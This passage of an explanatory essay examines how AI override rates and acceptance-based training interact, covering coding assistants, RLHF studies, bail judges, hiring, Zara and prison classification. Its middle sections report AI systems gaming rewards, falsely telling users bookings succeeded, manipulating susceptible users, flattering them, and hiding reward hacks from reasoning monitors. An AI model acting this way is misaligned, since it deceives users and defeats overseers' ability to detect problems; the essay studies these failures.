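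The reward in step 3 depends on whether someone accepted the output, not on whether it was right. If reviewers override a share h of wrong recommendations and a share f of right ones, a wrong recommendation earns 1 − h on average and a right one earns 1 − f. The extra reward for being right is therefore

(1 − f) − (1 − h) = h − f

With the careful Team A from the first example, a right recommendation earns about 0.90 more than a wrong one, but with Team B it earns only 0.15 more. If reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, the difference is zero and training does not make the model more accurate.

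Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers always override the 60 obvious errors, never notice the 40 subtle ones, and never override a correct recommendation. Training could remove the obvious errors in two ways.

| | Before training | Obvious errors become right answers | Obvious errors become subtle ones |
|---|---|---|---|
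| Obvious errors | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| **Override rate** | **6%** | **0%** | **0%** |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 40 | 100 |

Both new models earn the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Which one a company gets depends largely on whether the model can more easily learn to be right or to look right. Even the better model makes the 40 subtle errors, because those errors already earned full reward.

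### Coding assistants

Programmers accept or reject AI suggestions all day, which makes coding tools a natural place to try this kind of training. The company Cursor first used it on Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it was "highly effective". Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to check that nothing important has got worse, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

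Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users. After this training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest but suggest that the reward measured something useful.

Whether programmers accept a coding assistant's suggestions might be a good training signal. A programmer can reject a suggestion without filling in a form or persuading a supervisor, and often discovers a mistake soon after accepting it, when the program fails to run. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than an artificial test. Checking whether an edit stays in the code also gives users time to change their minds. But an edit can survive because nobody has noticed a problem, such as a security flaw that causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

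Composer still learned to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command. These examples never counted against Composer, so training led it to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it began asking more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. An underwriter does something similar by referring doubtful files to a team with a separate dashboard. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed how they calculated the reward.

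According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimized the original version of Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model offers 100 suggestions of 5 characters each and users accept 40, while another offers 100 suggestions of 40 characters each and users accept 25. The first has the higher acceptance rate, but the second saves programmers five times as much typing. GitHub also began to measure how much accepted text users kept, and reports that a later model raised this amount by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

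*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a newer Copilot model that is rewarded according to a second language model's grades of its edits. Microsoft uses acceptances and dismissals to compare versions after training, but dismissals can fall without any improvement in the model. When Microsoft stopped the editor from showing people suggestions they had already ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22% even though the model stayed the same.

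A developer can also use acceptance data only to decide which suggestions to show. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes a filter trained with accepted suggestions as good examples and ignored or rejected ones as bad. The filter can hide a poor suggestion but can't rewrite it to look better. It could still favor mistakes that users tend to miss.

### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

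The best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In RLHF, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of, and use its predictions as the reward.

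The study used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

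For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

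| Task | Reward based on | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. As a result, h, as defined earlier, fell, for example from 59% to 35% in the first row. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Invented statistics persuaded some evaluators. In programming, the trained model's faulty code was harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote.

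Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems with it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training software cut the stories off after roughly a tenth of their average length. About 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it had no way to identify a correct answer.

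Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preferences version of the reading experiment with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other version of the reading experiment. The fault was less severe in the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

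According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges don't always see the whole text either. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its setup as ordinary training and doesn't mention these limits, so its percentages are a poor guide to what RLHF usually does.

The experiment is still relevant to workplaces where reviewers don't have time to read the files. A reviewer with a quota of 120 cases an hour can judge only whether a recommendation sounds right, much like a reward model that never saw the story. Even then, training doesn't always make a model more misleading. Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

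### Training on a thumbs-up

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that training on user feedback has already caused this in real products. Carroll had also helped lead a study of that risk, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

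In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell whether an AI agent checked an applicant's income if the agent reports that it did and the screen doesn't show the check.

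In another scenario, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior such as drug use, but only with users who seemed likely to reward it. This happened even when just 2% of users were that easily influenced. If all of those users switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by only 2 percentage points, so a company looking at the average would probably not notice. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out harmful conversations, helped in some scenarios but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real users may react differently from the simulated ones, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

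In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

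OpenAI's automated tests had found no problems with the update, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive response from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

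The case doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the flattery, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the answer was right or that it was what the user wanted to hear.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

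Developers can see a similar effect when they train on a different sign of trouble. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can monitor it for reward hacking, earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

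Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

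If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

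This result is only indirect evidence about override rates, because no human reviewer accepted or rejected output in this run. But it shows the same effect on a different oversight signal. Training against a visible sign of a problem removed much of the sign while the problem remained. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### When reviewers are under pressure too

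An organization could lower its override rate both by pressing reviewers to accept recommendations and by training the model on what they accept. Each error a reviewer accepts would then enter the training data as a success.

The team described earlier, which received 50 wrong recommendations a month, cut its override rate from 8% to 4%, mostly by accepting wrong recommendations it would previously have overridden.

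| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations recorded as successes | 10 | 45 |
| Right recommendations recorded as failures | 40 | 35 |
| Extra reward for being right (h − f) | 0.76 | 0.06 |

After the target is introduced, only 5 of the 40 recorded failures are real, and a right recommendation receives hardly more reward than a wrong one. If the reviewers stopped overriding, every recommendation would receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the feedback.

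Under moderate pressure to override less, reviewers first give up the overrides they are least sure of. Training can then penalize the model for blatant mistakes but reward it for less obvious ones, which pushes it toward errors that reviewers let through. Reviewers may override its next version less often, and their manager could take that as a reason to lower the target further or give them less time per case. No company seems to have published evidence of this cycle, so it remains a prediction.

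Testing the new model might not reveal the damage. If the company checks the model's recommendations against past decisions, the 45 errors that reviewers accepted will count as correct answers. A model that repeats those errors will score better than one that gets the same cases right.

The same thing can happen without any reward for acceptance, if an algorithm learns from the results of earlier decisions. Suppose that, to meet a length-of-stay target like naviHealth's, staff end some patients' stays too early. If the insurer adds those stays to the data behind its predictions, the next predicted stays will be shorter. Staff who keep to the new predictions will have to send patients home earlier still.

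## When is pressure to override less justified?

Staff who send a patient home too early to meet a length-of-stay target have given up a correct override. But pressure not to override can also prevent mistakes. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant against an algorithm's advice, or a manager who rejects the best applicant for a job, harms someone by overriding. If most of an organization's overrides are harmful, discouraging them could do more good than harm. Amazon's executives could make this argument about the buyers whose forecasts were less accurate than the company's software, and studies of bail, retail and hiring support it.

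### Bad reasons to override

People sometimes override for reasons that have little to do with the case they are deciding. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than the human alternative.

Other reasons for overriding are worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a sentencing study in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. A judge might have a legitimate reason to be lenient with a very young defendant, but a defendant's race is not a legitimate reason to be harsher.

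*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* contrasts child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, whose overrides narrowed a racial gap, with judges whose discretion widened racial disparities in who stayed in jail before trial. An organization therefore can't assume that human discretion will make decisions fairer.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

The most detailed evidence on harmful overrides comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

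The city's algorithm added up points for things like a defendant's age, criminal record and charges, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode it in 18% of all cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailing 12% of those it recommended releasing. That 12% was roughly 3,800 cases, including defendants who stayed in jail because they didn't pay bail.

A judge may override simply because they are stricter or more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off. To separate this from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 people with the lowest risk scores, perhaps only 12 (15%) would have done so. The difference is

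ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm) = 20% − 15% = 5 percentage points

A positive ΔM means the judge was worse than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has a ΔM of zero.

The algorithm's figure is hard to work out, because its 80 would include some people the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they refused. In this court, though, chance largely determined which judge on a given type of shift heard a case, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such people behave when free. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for different risk scores.

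An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

An estimated 69% of the judges did worse even than a lottery that released the same number of people at random, though this result is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Judges also set money bail in 47% of cases, and some may have misjudged whether a defendant could pay. When the researchers counted only releases without money bail, the share of judges who did worse than a lottery fell to 8%, but nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm.

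### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The better judges also generally reduced, but did not eliminate, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

These judges overrode about as often as the weaker ones, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. A court that ranked its judges by override rate would have learned little or nothing about which of them were good.

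The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have, such as a defense lawyer's account of someone's ties to the community. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed this model, so the extra information probably helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which suggests that the information mostly distracted them.

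One such distraction was a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while already awaiting trial on another charge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, although those defendants were no more dangerous than before. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

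Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not reliably predict who was a good judge. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

### Merchants who kept car parts on the shelf

A company can test overrides more directly by following its staff in some places and its software in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a retailer of replacement car parts that did this. Its software flagged parts for removal from stores, and its merchants could override the software to keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.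 Because the choice of stores was random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result.

The merchants did better than the software with growth-stage products and worse with mature and declining ones. A product that is still catching on gives the software little sales history to learn from, and a merchant may know why demand is about to rise. For an old part with years of sales data, a merchant probably has less to add. The company could let merchants override the software for growing products and follow it for the others. A single limit on each merchant's override rate would most restrict those who manage many new products.

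### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired.

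The main measure of a hire was how long the worker stayed. Half of the workers whose departure was on record had left within 99 days, although the firms typically spent several weeks training them. Among 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. The test also raised job tenure by about 26% where the exception rate was average, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

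A manager could still have had good reasons for an exception, such as an unusually weak group of green applicants that month. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month.

- **Passed over for a yellow applicant:** the green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones, a difference small enough to be chance.
- **Passed over for a red applicant:** the green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones, and the yellow applicants about 12% longer.

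A firm with these results would have good reason to question managers who hire red applicants ahead of better-rated ones, but much less reason to stop managers from choosing between yellow and green.

The study was not an experiment, and it had no record of job offers, so a manager may have hired a yellow applicant only after a green one turned down an offer. The result held, however, when the analysis was limited to groups with at least as many green applicants as hires. In the firms that measured output, managers who made more exceptions didn't seem to find more productive workers either.

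In these firms, unlike in the bail court, a high override rate was a sign of poor judgment. But the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and the jobs involved no teamwork. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in complex jobs, and that limits on overrides could hurt managers who have information the test doesn't capture.

### How Zara reduced overrides without a target

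The fashion retailer Zara uses software to recommend price cuts during its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers overrode 39% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 54% in countries with franchises. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) investigates why.

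The managers' pay rose with revenue, so they had a reason to want the best prices. But many seemed to be following an old rule of thumb: cut a price whenever the stock looks likely to outlast the sale. Charging more and leaving a few items unsold is sometimes more profitable. The software's median recommendation was no further price cut that week, while the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%. In countries with Zara's own stores, managers also overrode more when they had more prices to set, apparently because they merged products into fewer price groups to save work.

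In 2011 Zara added a measure of revenue to the managers' screens, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it put the previous year's figure next to the current one, so that managers could tell whether they were doing well. The rate at which franchise managers agreed with the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in own-store countries. It rose by about 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had agreed least, and fell by about 5 among the quarter who had agreed most.

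Revenue improved too, but Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so the study can't show that the new display caused the improvement. It also didn't test whether individual overrides lost money. The evidence that they did comes mainly from the pilot and from how closely the overrides matched the old rule of thumb.

In the threshold rule, Zara's display probably lowered p, whereas an override target raises k even when the manager is right. A Zara manager who knew about a local holiday could still change the price without having to justify it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca advise companies in Zara's position to help managers understand the software rather than require them to follow it or monitor whether they do.

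### What changes as AI gets better

All of these systems are simple by today's standards, and better software strengthens the case against overriding. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same information, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

More recently, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" debate a diagnosis and decide which tests to order. On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

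Suppose one of these physicians insisted on their own diagnosis whenever it differed from the AI's. If the two made mistakes independently, in 100 of the very hard cases the physician would be right and the AI wrong about 6 times, and the reverse would happen about 53 times. The physician would overrule almost nine correct AI diagnoses for every wrong one they fixed. Discouraging that habit would very likely help patients.

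The study doesn't show how well physicians would check the AI's work, which is a different task from diagnosing alone. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports an objection by TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The AI was still wrong in about one in six of the hardest cases, so a physician who sees that it has misread a test result has good reason to override it.

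As an AI's errors become rarer, a larger share of overrides will be wrong even if reviewers are as good as before. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 recommendations, catch 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly override 4% of the right ones. In the last column, the remaining errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 40% of them.

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 1% | AI wrong in 1%, errors harder to spot |
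|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 160 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong overrides | 32 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 83% | 51% | 17% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions without review | 200 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 72 | 48 | 42 | 46 |

The reviewers prevent 128 wrong decisions when they work with the least accurate AI, but the same reviewers add about 32 wrong decisions when the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. They prevent as many as they add when the AI is wrong in just under 5% of cases.

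The table may be too pessimistic, because reviewers who learn that the AI has improved should override less readily. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong override in the third column, or about ten times as much in the last column. A missed cancer could easily be ten times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. For a clearance price, where both mistakes cost similar amounts of money, accepting every recommendation would be better.

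An average error rate can also hide cases in which the AI is much less reliable. An AI that is wrong in 1% of all cases might be wrong in 30% of cases of some new kind. The car-parts software, for example, was probably less reliable for growing products. Reviewers' overrides in such cases could be valuable even if most of their other overrides are mistakes.

### Limiting some overrides or all of them

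Evidence that the average override does harm is a good reason to limit who may override, or in which cases. It doesn't by itself justify capping everyone at the same rate, because that would also restrain the best reviewers.

In part of their bail study, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups, using a looser definition of a good judge. Compared with the algorithm, the weaker group's decisions raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points, while the better group's lowered it by 1.5. The overall average was an increase of 2.4 points, so the better group must have handled roughly a fifth of the cases. Letting the algorithm choose whom to release in every case would therefore prevent about 24 instances of misconduct per 1,000 released defendants, compared with about 27 if it chose only in the weaker judges' cases.

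The difference is small, so a court that can't tell which judges override well might reasonably prefer following the algorithm in every case to leaving things as they are. But this is an argument for full enforcement, not for a lower override rate. If the court told every judge to cut their override rate from 18% to 9%, the better judges would have to give up half of their overrides, which were useful on average, and the weaker judges would keep half of theirs. The weaker judges might not give up their worst overrides first, because they would need to know which ones were most likely to be mistakes.

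A court needs to know what happened after its judges' decisions to work out which judges perform better. In the bail study, a judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second half, though imprecisely. The court could use such a record to decide who gets more discretion. But it had about 600 cases per judge, and many organizations have far fewer per reviewer. Those organizations may find it easier to limit overrides by type of case, because they can combine the results of all their reviewers.

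General pressure to agree may not remove any of the harmful overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little. An election differs from an override target, since voters are more likely to punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime than for jailing someone who would not have committed one.

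## Does a minimum or an acceptable range work better than a maximum?

If a court orders its judges to override less, a judge who never overrides has nothing to explain. Data protection regulators are more suspicious of such reviewers, because someone who always agrees with an AI may not be checking it. This gives firms a reason to show some overrides, and can lead to a minimum rate or an acceptable range. Once the AI makes few enough mistakes, a minimum forces reviewers to override correct recommendations. A range is better than a maximum at drawing attention to careless agreement, as long as someone reads the files when a rate falls outside it, rather than penalizing the reviewers.

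### What regulators make of constant agreement

Under UK data protection law, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. A bank that refuses credit this way must let applicants contest the refusal and request a human review, and it faces tighter limits on using sensitive information such as health records. The bank can avoid these requirements by having an underwriter review each case, but only if the review is meaningful.

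The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that for a review to be real, the reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Every case needs such a review, so spot checks are not enough, and the firm should record what the reviewer did. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that this guidance was still a draft in August 2026, and that the ICO also has to write a code that courts must take into account.

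Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that firms flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may then count as solely automated. Under this advice, agreement alone is not a failure. A reviewer who accepts 99 out of 100 recommendations and can show that they assessed them would pass, even though someone who accepts only 90 might fail for lack of such evidence.

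None of this guidance sets an override rate, but the ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, tells organizations to log each override and the reasons for it. It also asks for a log of review decisions in general, which avoids some of the imbalance in the Home Office's forms. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* adds that reviewers should be able to explain acceptances as well as rejections, and should be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding. An employer that punished staff for exceeding a maximum override rate would struggle to meet that last condition.

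The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises organizations to presume that a system is making the decisions itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who often followed an algorithm's estimate of a suspect's risk of reoffending. The EDPS also recognizes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. It judges oversight by its effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm, and does not specify an override rate.

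Dutch law makes a similar distinction between solely automated decisions and those with meaningful human intervention. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) aims to help organizations put such intervention into practice. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the draft expects assessors to have the authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when necessary. The final version followed in July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. These standards apply to individual cases, so a monthly override percentage can't show whether a reviewer met them.

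Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify an override rate either. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The Act requires these systems to keep automatic logs, but Article 14 doesn't require a count of overrides. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that the duty of human oversight for AI used to manage workers begins in December 2027.

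An override log may be the easiest evidence a firm can produce that its reviewers don't simply approve whatever the AI recommends, but a log with no overrides looks bad even if the AI made no mistakes. This gives firms an incentive to add overrides for appearances, though nobody seems to have documented a firm doing so.

### How "routinely" becomes 5%

A compliance team can't easily track a word like "routinely", so advisers offer a number. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organizations, suggests that an override rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping in work where one would expect some disagreement, but it does not explain why it chose 5%. It adds that the AI may simply be very accurate, and recommends comparing the rate with a baseline from the first months of use, when reviewers were more vigilant.

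A manager who copies only the number leaves out these qualifications. Teams A and B from the first example would both set off the alarm, although Team A catches most of the AI's errors and Team B misses most of them. The baseline only partly solves this. If the developer has improved the model since the first months, the rate should have fallen, and a careful team will look as if it has stopped paying attention.

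### The 5 to 15 percent range in US prisons

A 2003 brief from the National Institute of Corrections recommended discretionary overrides for 5 to 15 percent of prisoners. The second edition of the agency's guide for prisons, *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), keeps that range and calls it "the general standard." The guide supports a maximum because misused overrides can make decisions inconsistent, which was the problem that scoring systems were meant to solve. It supports a minimum because staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgment and will leave some prisoners at the wrong security level.

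These reasons justify worrying about both extremes, but they don't explain why the limits should be 5 and 15 rather than, say, 2 and 10. Hardyman and Austin cite no study where they give these figures. Austin also wrote the 2003 brief, so the later guide is not independent support for the earlier one. The range may reflect what they saw at the many agencies they worked with. If so, it could help identify an unusual prison system, but it would not show that prisons place people more accurately when their rate is within the range.

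The guide also recommends that about half of discretionary overrides raise a prisoner's security level and half lower it. This helps because staff could stay within the 5 to 15 percent range while only raising security levels. But an even split is right only if the scoring system errs equally in both directions. Hardyman and Austin themselves report that several prison systems worry about assigning women to higher security than they need, because the traditional risk factors came from the records of male prisoners. If that worry is justified, most correct overrides for women would lower their level, and staff who aimed for an even split would have to raise some women's levels without good reason.

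Mislabeling can also move an agency into or out of the range. Under the prison standard, the logged discretionary overrides of the federal probation officers described earlier would have barely met the requirement, but the corrected figure would have fallen short.

### New Mexico's 76% and 6%

New Mexico shows how much depends on which overrides an agency counts. *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* (Severson, 2024) examined the most recent security decision for each person in the state's prisons on February 14, 2024. Some were initial classifications, made soon after a prisoner arrives, and the rest were reclassifications. Of the 688 people with an initial classification, 447 scored for Level I, the least restrictive, but only 30 were living at that level.

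Most of the difference came from rules that required staff to place a prisoner higher. Apart from these mandatory overrides, staff made few discretionary ones.

| | Initial classification | Reclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 688 | 3,399 |
| All overrides | 520 (76%) | 1,965 (58%) |
| Mandatory overrides | 480 (70%) | 1,893 (56%) |
| Discretionary overrides | 40 (6%) | 72 (2%) |
| Discretionary overrides as a share of prisoners whom no rule had moved | 19% | 5% |

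A manager who compared the 76% with the 5% to 15% range would conclude that staff were ignoring the scoring system. The discretionary rate of 6% is just inside the range, and the 2% for reclassifications is below it. Staff have less reason to use their own judgment once a rule has moved a prisoner, so it may be fairer to leave those prisoners out of the denominator, as in the last row. The same 40 discretionary decisions then give a rate of 19%, which is above the range.

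An earlier report, *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024), found that 93% of overrides were mandatory among people admitted from 2015 to 2021. The most common reason for moving someone up from Level I was a medical or mental health need, since some lower-security prisons lacked the necessary services. One staff member objected that a man was being held at a higher level because he was on insulin.

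Prisoners who scored for Level I but moved to a higher level for health reasons averaged 0.56 rule violations over the next six months, compared with 0.94 for those who stayed at Level I. The prisoners who moved were probably no more dangerous than their scores suggested, although a stricter prison may also have given them fewer chances to break rules. Severson and colleagues recommended dropping the mandatory overrides for health and for outstanding felony charges, and providing the services at lower levels instead. Telling staff to override less would not have helped, because they had no choice in these cases.

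In focus groups with 46 staff, many wanted to place prisoners who kept breaking the same rules at a higher level, because the scoring system counted repeated violations of the same class only once in two years. A discretionary override needed approval from a central office, whereas a supervisor could approve a mandatory one. The extra step may have discouraged some discretionary overrides and contributed to their low rate, but the reports don't test this.

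### How reviewers can meet a minimum

A maximum raises k, the burden of an override in the threshold rule, and a minimum lowers it. If a team is below its minimum, each additional override brings a benefit, so k becomes negative. With B and C both equal to 1, a k of −0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The reviewer then overrides even when there is only a 20% chance that the AI is wrong, so up to four in five of the extra overrides could be mistakes.

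A reviewer can also meet the minimum with changes that hardly matter. If altering any part of a recommendation counts as an override, an underwriter can accept an approval but cut the credit limit from $5,000 to $4,950. The customer barely notices the change, but in the log it looks like independent judgment. The bank could prevent this by counting only reversals, but a team that was short of overrides would then have to reverse recommendations it agreed with.

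The padding at the Chinese company that required 200 AI queries a month is a closer parallel for a minimum override rate than for a maximum, because a query quota and a minimum both require more of something that people can easily produce.

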